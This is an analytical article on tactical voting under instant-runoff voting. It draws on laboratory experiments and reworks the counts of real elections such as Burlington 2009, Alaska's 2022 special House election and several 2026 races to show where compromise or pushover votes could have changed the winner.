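If the participant votes sincerely, A and B tie for last place and a random draw eliminates one of them. If A is eliminated, the participant's ballot passes to B, who ties with C at two votes each. If B is eliminated, B's ballot passes to C in the left-hand election, and C wins by three votes to one. In the right-hand election it passes to A, who ties with C. If the participant instead swaps A and B, B has two votes at once and ties with C. This is better than voting sincerely in the left-hand election but worse in the right-hand one.

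The same ballots were best under Borda, where participants could mostly tell when swapping would earn them more. Under IRV, they swapped almost as often when it lost them money as when it earned them more.

The results across all six elections were similar. A ballot was optimal if no other ballot would have earned more on average. On the first attempt, 35.4 per cent of ballots were optimal under IRV and 49.2 per cent under Borda. The IRV share was lower even though IRV often had more than one optimal ballot, so a participant choosing at random would have found one about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under Borda.

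Even the optimal IRV ballots seem to have owed a good deal to luck. Dellis and Kröger found that participants submitted the same rankings 34.4 per cent of the time in elections where those rankings were not optimal, almost as often as when they were. Under Borda, the rate was 20.4 per cent when the rankings were not optimal, less than half the rate when they were.

Only 20.0 per cent of the IRV ballots were sincere, although supporters of IRV often argue that people who find tactics too complicated will just vote sincerely. The share under Borda was 18.6 per cent, a negligible difference. The most common choice, made on 38.5 per cent of IRV ballots, was to swap the top two candidates. On average, 34 per cent of participants did this in the three elections where it was optimal, and 43 per cent did in the three where it was not. The second average includes one election in which the swapped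 ballot was also the closest to those of the computerised voters, which may have made it more attractive.

Dellis and Kröger note that swapping resembles the usual tactic under plurality, in which supporters of a trailing candidate vote for their second choice. Canada elects its Parliament by plurality, so participants may have brought the habit with them, though the experiment cannot show this.

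### What tactical voting earned

The published ballots and prizes make it possible to work out what simpler habits would have earned under IRV in the same six elections.

| Way of voting under IRV | Average earnings per election |
|---|---|
| The optimal ballot every time | $25.94 |
| Always swapping the top two | $24.58 |
| Always voting sincerely | $24.27 |
| What participants did, first attempt | $23.21 |
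| What participants did, second attempt | $23.32 |

A perfect tactician would have earned $1.67 more per election than someone who always voted sincerely. The participants earned about a dollar less than a sincere voter would have, even though they could see every ballot. Always swapping would have done slightly better than always voting sincerely, but only because the researchers had chosen elections in which each was optimal half the time. Sincere voting would do better in an electorate where compromises seldom work.

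Participants did not learn much from seeing the result and voting again in the same election. They changed their ballots 47 per cent of the time under IRV and 26 per cent under Borda, so they apparently felt less sure of their IRV choices. The share of optimal ballots rose from 35.4 to 38.8 per cent under IRV, which could be due to chance, and from 49.2 to 53.5 per cent under Borda, which probably is not. Of those who had found an optimal ballot, 92 per cent submitted it again under Borda, but only 61 per cent under IRV.

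Average earnings rose by 11 cents between the two attempts under IRV and by 67 cents under Borda, from $28.33 to $29.00. Dellis and Kröger attribute about half of the gap in earnings between the two rules to differences in how participants voted, and the rest to the way each rule picks a winner. On the second attempt, participants would have earned 34 cents more under IRV if they had submitted the rankings they chose for Borda. Earnings were more equal under IRV, with few participants earning much more than others.

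Participants who thought longer or were more numerate cast optimal ballots more often under Borda, but not under IRV. Those with a master's degree or doctorate did somewhat better. Only two people found an optimal ballot in all 12 of their first attempts, and they took an average of 170 seconds per IRV election and 81 per Borda election. The 17 people who got at least nine right also took longer on IRV elections than on Borda elections.

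IRV's complexity therefore made tactical voting harder, as its supporters say, but it did not lead people to vote sincerely. Many were worse off because they tried tactics that did not work.

### Repeated elections on a left–right line

An older experiment seems to contradict this. Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010), in *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, concluded that people vote sincerely under IRV, which they called the single transferable vote.

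The experiment had 734 participants in 23 sessions in Paris, Lille and Montreal, in groups of 21 or about 63. Five candidates stood on a line from 0 to 20, with A at 1, B at 6, C at 10, D at 14 and E at 19. Each participant was given a position on the line and earned 20 euros (or Canadian dollars) minus the distance from that position to the winner. Each group held four elections in a row under the same rule, with the results announced after each one. Participants could not communicate with each other.

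Every group voted under both plurality and two-round rules. Some also used approval voting, and four groups of 21 used IRV. The researchers compared each vote with the one a sincere voter would cast and, except under IRV, with the one an ideal tactical voter would cast.

Under plurality, people quickly learned to vote tactically. In the cases where each theory made a single prediction, the sincere theory correctly predicted 69 per cent of votes in the first election and 45 per cent in the fourth, while the tactical theory's accuracy rose from 54 to 87 per cent. Under approval voting, where the best tactic is also simple, the tactical theory correctly predicted 87 per cent of votes.

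In two-round elections, the best description of how people voted was a rule of thumb that they choose their favourite among the three strongest candidates. It predicted 71 per cent of votes, against 57 per cent for the tactical theory. The tactical theory did worst among moderate voters in cases that called for something like a compromise vote. For example, a voter at position 7 would earn 19 if B won, 17 if C won and 13 if D won. If B and D reach the last round, each has an even chance of winning, so the voter would earn 16 on average. If C reaches the last round, C wins, so the voter's best vote is C rather than B. Of the 91 voters between the centre and the extremes whose best vote was not their sincere one, only 17 cast their best vote. People readily deserted a candidate who was sure to lose, but they seldom deserted one with a good chance of reaching the last round.

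For the IRV elections, Van der Straeten and colleagues checked whether voters had ranked each pair of candidates on their ballots in the sincere order. They did not calculate the best tactical ballot, because that would have required each voter to predict everyone else's full ranking. About nine pairs in ten were in the sincere order, but the share fell from 96 per cent in the first election to 88 per cent in the fourth.

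This measure may overstate how sincere voters were. A ranking of five candidates contains ten pairs, and swapping the top two reverses only one of them, so if every participant had done this, nine pairs out of ten would still have been in order. The real ballots averaged nearly one reversed pair each, as Dellis and Kröger also point out, so the two experiments are compatible. Some participants may have reversed several pairs and others none, and the published totals do not show which candidates they moved.

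C's results are better evidence that people missed the compromise. C was the Condorcet winner and won 79 per cent of elections under approval voting and about half under plurality and two-round voting. Under IRV, C won none of the 16, because B and D took first preferences from C on both sides. In each of those elections, 12 of the 21 participants were closer to C than to the winner, and C would have had an immediate majority if all 12 had ranked C first. Each group had four tries, with the votes counted in front of them each time, and no group elected C. But 16 elections among 84 people is a small sample, and participants who could not talk to each other had no way to agree on C.

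### From small groups to mass elections

The main difference between laboratory groups and electorates is how much one ballot matters. With four voters and three candidates, one person's ballot makes a difference under both IRV and Borda in 81 per cent of all possible elections, and Dellis and Kröger used only elections of this kind. A participant could therefore earn several dollars by thinking hard. In a city or a country, one ballot is very unlikely to decide anything, so few people have a personal reason to work out whether a tactical vote would help. If they do vote tactically, it is more likely because a party, a newspaper or a friend has told them that their favourite cannot win.

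Small groups also produce many ties. Much of the difficulty in Dellis and Kröger's experiment came from working out the effects of the random draws that broke them, which hardly ever matter when thousands vote. A supporter of B in a large election has simpler questions to answer, such as whether B would lose the last round and whether C would win it in B's place.

Real voters, however, have far less information than the participants in Canada, who knew every ranking. Van der Straeten and colleagues also observe that a real election is not followed at once by an identical one, though voters do have years of politics to learn from. They add that many people may have one clear favourite and not care much who wins otherwise. Such voters have less to gain from a compromise than participants who were paid according to the winning candidate's position.

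The experiments are therefore better evidence about individuals working alone than about campaigns. In the Australian seats where independents beat Liberals, Labor supporters knew from past results that Labor could not win, and many apparently acted on that, probably without working out the count themselves.

Voters' habit of swapping their top two choices could still change the result of a large election without any coordination. In the compromise example, scaled up to 1,000 voters, A has 400 first preferences, B 350 and C 250, and A wins if everyone votes sincerely. If a fifth of each candidate's supporters instead put their second choice first, about half the rate in the Canadian experiment, the totals become 346 for A, 304 for B and 350 for C. B drops out, and C beats A by 654 to 346.

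Any swapping rate above 14 per cent has the same effect. The 70 supporters of B who swapped gained, since C is their second choice and A their last. The 80 supporters of A who swapped made their favourite lose. If those 80 had voted sincerely while the 70 still swapped, C would have dropped out with 270 votes and A would have beaten B by 530 to 470.

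## Real elections in which a tactical vote would have changed the winner

Some American cities and states publish an anonymous record of every ranked ballot, so researchers can rerun a count with a few ballots changed. They have found a few elections in which a modest number of tactical voters could have changed the winner. The two best known are Burlington's mayoral election of 2009 and Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022. In both, the candidate who would have beaten every rival head to head was eliminated in third place.

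All these calculations treat the published ballots as sincere, which nobody can check.

### Burlington, 2009

The final three candidates for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, were Kurt Wright, a Republican; Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; and Andy Montroll, a Democrat. Graham-Squire and McCune report the ballots as they stood after the other candidates were eliminated.

| First choice | Ballots | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice |
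|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | 3,297 | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 |
| Kiss | 2,982 | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 |
| Montroll | 2,554 | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 |

Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. On the same ballots, Montroll would have won head-to-head against both Kiss, by 4,067 to 3,477, and Wright, by 4,597 to 3,668.

The voters with reason to regret their ballots were the 1,513 who ranked Wright first and Montroll second, because Kiss, their last choice, won. Montroll was 743 votes behind Wright, so 372 of these voters could have put him ahead by ranking him first. Wright would then have had 2,925 votes, Montroll 2,926 and Kiss 2,982, so Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have won. Those 372 voters were about a quarter of the 1,513, or 4 per cent of everyone who voted, and the plan would still have worked if all 1,513 had joined in.

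No other tactic would have changed the winner. If 744 of these voters had stayed at home, Wright would have come last, but Montroll would have lost to Kiss by 3,323 to 3,477. A pushover was impossible because Kiss had slightly more than a third of the votes.

It is much harder to say that Wright's supporters should have known to switch. Wright led when three candidates were left and lost the last round by only 250 votes. A perfectly random poll of 500 voters would have put Wright ahead of Kiss about one time in four. If Wright really had been ahead, the same 372 voters would have made their favourite lose by switching. Ballots do not record motives, so some of Montroll's first preferences may have come from people who preferred Wright, but there were too few of them to keep Montroll from being eliminated.

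Burlington repealed the system after this election.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska held a special election in 2022 after its congressman, Don Young, died. It was the state's first election with ranked ballots, and about 190,000 people voted, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026). The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. The ballots below come from *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) and leave out write-in candidates.

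| First choice | Ballots | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 |
| Palin | 58,973 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 |
| Begich | 53,810 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 |

In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the U.S. House, Begich was eliminated before the final round. Only half of his ballots went to Palin, the other Republican, and Peltola beat her by 91,266 to 86,026. Head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

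The 34,049 Palin supporters who ranked Begich second got their last choice. If 2,582 of them, fewer than one in 13, had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won. Any larger number of them would also have worked. Begich would also have won if between 5,164 and 8,407 of them had not voted.

Graham-Squire and McCune think Alaska's August 2022 special House election is the only American election in which voters might have realised they should compromise. There were only three candidates, and Palin was famous and polarising while Peltola was neither, so a Palin supporter could probably have guessed that Peltola would beat her. Few Palin supporters seem to have compromised by ranking Begich first, and 2,582 more would have had to do so for him to win.

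The same three candidates stood again in November, with a fourth who took less than 2 per cent. Palin's supporters now had the August result to go on, which is better information than any poll, but Palin still finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune take this as evidence that voters do not respond tactically even when they are well informed. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because by November Peltola had gained enough support to beat Begich as well as Palin one to one, so Palin's supporters could not have changed the winner by ranking Begich first.

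Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, confirmed from the ballots that Begich would have won both head-to-head contests. Clelland also estimated that Peltola would probably still have won under approval voting, but that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR voting, in which voters score the candidates and the two with the highest scores meet in a runoff.

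The election also had an upward monotonicity failure. If 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated and Peltola would have lost to Begich. Graham-Squire and McCune doubt that anyone would try to engineer this. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) objects that it could happen without anyone trying. Peltola might have lost some supporters to Palin late in the campaign and won because of it, and the final ballots would look the same. This objection, like the complaint of FairVote's critics, is about fairness rather than tactics.

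### Eight elections out of 182

Graham-Squire and McCune collected ballots from 182 American elections for public office between 2004 and 2022, all of them single-winner contests in which nobody had a majority of first preferences. Among these they found:

- two elections that defeated a Condorcet winner, Burlington and Alaska;
- four with a monotonicity failure, of which three had an upward failure and two a downward one;
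- one with a no-show paradox, in Alaska;
- seven in which some group could have gained by compromising.

Only eight of the 182 elections had any of these problems. At least 100 other ranked elections in the same places had a majority winner in the first round, so fewer than 3 per cent of all the ranked elections were affected. Earlier counts, which used smaller sets that overlap with this one, found even fewer problems. One covered 147 of the 182 elections and found that a Condorcet winner lost only in Burlington.

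The next table lists the eight elections. For Oakland, Berkeley and the 2017 Minneapolis election, the last column gives a number that Graham-Squire and McCune found to be enough to change the winner. The other numbers follow from the published ballots.

| Election | Winner | Who could have won | Tactical votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | McCarthy | Goings | 14,792 to 26,481 |
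| Burlington mayor, 2009 | Kiss | Montroll | 372 or more |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | Quan | Kaplan | about 2,400 |
| Berkeley council, District 2, 2016 | Davila | Armstrong-Temple | about 130 |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 3, 2017 | Fletcher | Bildsoe | about 370 |
| San Francisco supervisor, District 7, 2020 | Melgar | Engardio, by pushover | 798 to 802 |
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Worlobah | Arab, by pushover | 80 to 112 |
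| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | Peltola | Begich | 2,582 or more |

The Burlington, Alaska and 2021 Minneapolis elections are the only ones here in which the tactic would still have worked if everybody who preferred the compromise candidate to the winner had used it. In the others, as in Pierce County, it would have failed if too many voters had switched.

The San Francisco election is the clearest real example of how small the margin for a successful pushover can be. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar beat Engardio. For Melgar to come last instead, at least 798 of Engardio's supporters would have had to rank Nguyen first. But on the original ballots Engardio would have beaten Nguyen in the last round by only 1,606 votes, and each switch would have cut that lead by two. With 803 switchers Engardio and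 Nguyen would have tied, and with 804 Nguyen would have won. The tactic therefore needed between 798 and 802 switchers in an election with 39,322 ballots.

Overshooting could still have helped the 3,316 Engardio supporters who preferred Nguyen to Melgar. If between 804 and 2,466 of them had switched, they would have elected Nguyen, their second choice, instead of Melgar, their last. By Graham-Squire and McCune's broad definition, this election was therefore also open to a compromise, although they do not list it as one. They warn that their search programs can miss cases, so the count of seven is probably a minimum.

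McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, describe that election as the first known American political election without a Condorcet winner. Worlobah beat Arab by 19 votes in the last round, but Gordon would have beaten Worlobah, and Arab would have beaten Gordon.

There were 908 voters who ranked Arab first, Gordon second and Worlobah last. If 80 to 112 of them had put Gordon first, Arab would have won. If 113 or more had done so, Gordon would have won. These voters would have preferred either result to the one sincere voting produced, and no number of switchers would have given them a worse one. This is as good an opportunity for tactical voting as real ballots have produced, and it depended on Worlobah's 19-vote lead over Arab. If Arab had led by 19 votes instead, Arab's supporters would already have been getting their first choice,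 and 113 switchers would have made Gordon the winner.

Scottish council elections show similar rates, though they use the single transferable vote to elect several councillors per ward. The same programs found an upward monotonicity failure in 21 of the 1,079 Scottish elections searched, about 2 per cent. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* also mentions a 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, which is not among the 182.

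### Australian seats

Australia has used IRV for over a century, but its federal elections are hard to check for cases where a tactical vote would have changed the winner. The Australian Electoral Commission publishes the round-by-round count for each House seat but not the ranking on every ballot, so outsiders cannot work out who would have won most of the pairwise contests.

Tactical voting might also have changed the winner of the 2009 state by-election in Frome, South Australia. The three serious candidates were a Liberal, a Labor candidate and an independent, Geoff Brock. The Liberal led, and the party claimed victory on election night because it expected to face Labor in the last round. Brock then moved ahead of Labor by a few dozen votes, Labor dropped out, and Labor's preferences elected Brock. If slightly more than that number of Liberal voters had ranked Labor first, Brock would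 have dropped out instead, and the Liberal would probably have won. Nobody could have known this before polling day, since the order of the second and third candidates was uncertain for days afterwards.

In Australia, some Labor supporters in Liberal seats ranked an independent first. Their ballots were compromise votes if they still liked Labor best, and the surveys and Senate comparisons suggest that many did. This is the best evidence that a large number of real voters have used a tactic that works under IRV. Australian how-to-vote cards are not examples of this tactic, because they put the party's own candidate first.

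### Pacts in New York and minor candidates in Alaska

In New York City's Democratic primary for mayor in June 2025, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander each asked their supporters to rank the other second. Mamdani had about 44 per cent of first preferences, the former governor Andrew Cuomo 36 and Lander 11. Mamdani beat Cuomo in the last round by about 56 per cent to 44.

A Lander supporter who followed the pact's advice still ranked Lander first. If the voter also preferred Mamdani to Cuomo, the ballot was sincere, and the pact only encouraged people to fill in a second choice they might otherwise have left blank. The pact also did not change the winner. Mamdani won by about 130,000 votes, slightly more than Lander's first-preference total of about 120,000, so Mamdani would have won even if none of Lander's ballots had transferred to him.

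Before the US House election of November 2024, Alaska's Republicans wanted to avoid another split between two candidates. Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican lieutenant governor, finished third in the primary, behind Peltola and Begich, and dropped out under pressure from the party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump-backed Republican Nick Begich beats Democratic Rep. Mary Peltola* (2024). The fourth-place Republican also withdrew. The withdrawals helped Begich because some of Dahlstrom's ballots would have gone to Peltola or to nobody if she had stayed in and been eliminated, as some of Begich's own had in 2022. Begich was ahead of both Republicans, so he did not need them to withdraw to avoid elimination himself.

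John Wayne Howe of the Alaskan Independence Party and Eric Hafner, a Democrat, took their places on the ballot. The Anchorage Daily News' *A week to go* (2024) reported that a group supporting Peltola then ran advertisements for Howe on the advice of national Democratic operatives. Peltola's own campaign also ran advertisements favourable to Howe. Alaska Public Media's *In Alaska's U.S. House election* (2024) found that they were aimed mainly at middle-aged men, who tended to favour Begich.

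The advertisements could not have worked as a pushover, though they resemble one, because Howe got only 4 per cent. They could hurt Begich only if people who would otherwise have voted for him ranked Howe first and left Begich off the ballot. None of the resulting ballots were tactical, because nobody was asking Peltola's supporters to rank Howe first, and a voter persuaded to like Howe best was voting sincerely.

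Begich led Peltola by 6,829 first-preference votes, according to RCVis' *Alaska General Election for US Representative* (2024), and won by about 8,000, so transfers from the two minor candidates helped him a little. According to the Juneau Independent, more than 7,000 voters ranked only Howe and Hafner. Begich would still have won if all of them had also ranked Peltola. Nobody knows how many of those voters the advertisements influenced.

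### November 2026 in Alaska and Maine

Alaska's 2026 elections followed the same pattern. Much of the detailed analysis comes from FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, but its figures come from the state's official count and published ballots.

In the US Senate race, a retired teacher called Daniel J. Sullivan ran against the Republican incumbent, Senator Dan S. Sullivan. *Peltola campaign and national Dems recruited spoiler candidates* (Ruskin and Stone, 2026) describes a New York Times report that Peltola's campaign and national Democrats had recruited candidates, including the teacher, to draw votes from the senator. All of those accused deny it, and state and federal investigations had begun by the time officials certified the result, according to *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (Alaska Beacon, 2026). Outside groups had also spent over $2 million promoting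 unknown candidates before the August primary, according to *Super PACs try to game Alaska's open primary for U.S. Senate* (KTOO, 2026).

The second Dan Sullivan, a teacher, did not change the result. Peltola won 144,573 first preferences, just over half, so the count ended there. Hutchinson (2026), in *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, gives the teacher 4,829 and another minor Republican, Gerald Heikes, 6,229. If all of those had gone to Senator Sullivan, he would have had 143,112, still fewer than Peltola. Voters who mistook the teacher for the senator could also have corrected the mistake by ranking the senator second. Of the teacher's voters, 34 per cent preferred Peltola to the senator, 23 per cent preferred the senator, and 43 per cent ranked neither.

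In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, Republicans urged their voters to "rank the red", meaning every Republican on the ballot. *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 67 per cent of those who put a Republican first gave a second choice, compared with 25 per cent of those who put the Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, first. Like the New York pact, the campaign asked for second choices that most Republicans probably held anyway. It could not have helped against Kreiss-Tomkins, who won 51 per cent of first preferences.

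The US House race went to a ranked count. Begich led Bill Hill, an independent, by 47.5 per cent to 41.7 on first preferences and won the final count by 51.35 to 48.65. A Democrat, Matt Schultz, had withdrawn and endorsed Hill. Hafner stood again, from a federal prison, and the state Democratic Party asked voters not to support him, but he still had 7.3 per cent on election night (Hanson 2026, *Forget the second Dan Sullivan. Eric Hafner was Alaska’s bigger spoiler*).

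When Hafner was eliminated, 45 per cent of his ballots went to Hill, 6 per cent went to Begich and 49 per cent went to neither. If Hafner's final share was close to 7.3 per cent, the ballots that went to neither were about 3.6 per cent of the total, in an election decided by 2.7 points. If they had split between Hill and Begich in the same proportion as Hafner's other ballots, the last round would have been close to a tie. Some of these voters may have had no preference between Begich and Hill, but any who preferred Hill hurt Hill's chances by leaving second place blank, and doing so did not help Hafner.

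Kevin McCabe lost one of the state's legislative races to Doug Massie, a fellow Republican, by three votes after the ranked count. He asked for a recount.

Alaskans also voted against repealing the system, by about 54 per cent to 46. The Alaska Republican Party had campaigned for repeal, and the repeal campaign cited the two Sullivans as evidence that the system produces absurd results. A similar measure failed in 2024 by only 743 votes, 160,973 to 160,230 (Percival 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*).

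Maine's two ranked elections for Congress in November 2026 offered no opportunity for tactical voting, because each had only one Democrat and one Republican on the ballot, plus any write-in candidates. Troy Jackson, a Democrat, defeated Senator Susan Collins with about 54 per cent of the first choices counted by the next morning (Hutchinson, 2026, *Initial results from Maine's November 2026 RCV elections*). In the 2nd District, a ranked count confirmed that the Republican Paul LePage had beaten the Democrat Matt Dunlap (Hutchinson, 2026, *Ranked choice voting confirms LePage win in Maine 2nd District*).

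### Why backfires leave no trace

Very few deliberate attempts at tactical voting are on record. The Australian voters who moved from Labor to independents are the only large group here that probably cast tactical ballots. The pact in New York and the Republican appeals in Alaska were attempts to win second choices. The Alaskan advertising and the alleged recruitment of candidates were campaign tactics meant to influence other people's sincere votes. No group in these elections is known to have tried a pushover.

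Few such elections are documented, partly because published ballots don't show whether tactical votes decided the result. If 2,582 of Palin's supporters had ranked Begich first in August 2022, the ballots would have shown Begich beating both rivals head-to-head and winning, and the election would not have become well known.

A backfire is just as hard to detect. Suppose that Wright had been 250 votes ahead of Kiss in Burlington's final round instead of 250 behind, and that 372 of Wright's supporters had ranked Montroll first because they feared Wright would lose. Montroll would have won instead of Wright. Anyone reading the ballots afterwards would have counted those 372 people as Montroll supporters and concluded that the Condorcet winner had been elected. A failed pushover would look like a win for a rival who was more popular than expected.

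These records contain no backfires and no proven successes, but that is not evidence that tactical voting is safe or that it fails. To find out whether it worked or backfired, a researcher would have to ask voters for their real order of preference and compare it with their ballots.

Australian results offer a partial check on whether Labor's supporters gave away a seat by compromising. The electoral commission also counts every House seat as a contest between Labor and the Liberal–National Coalition, even where an independent reached the last round. A ballot that ranks the independent first, Labor second and the Liberal last counts for Labor in that contest. If Labor loses this count, its supporters did not give the seat away, but if Labor wins it, they may have.
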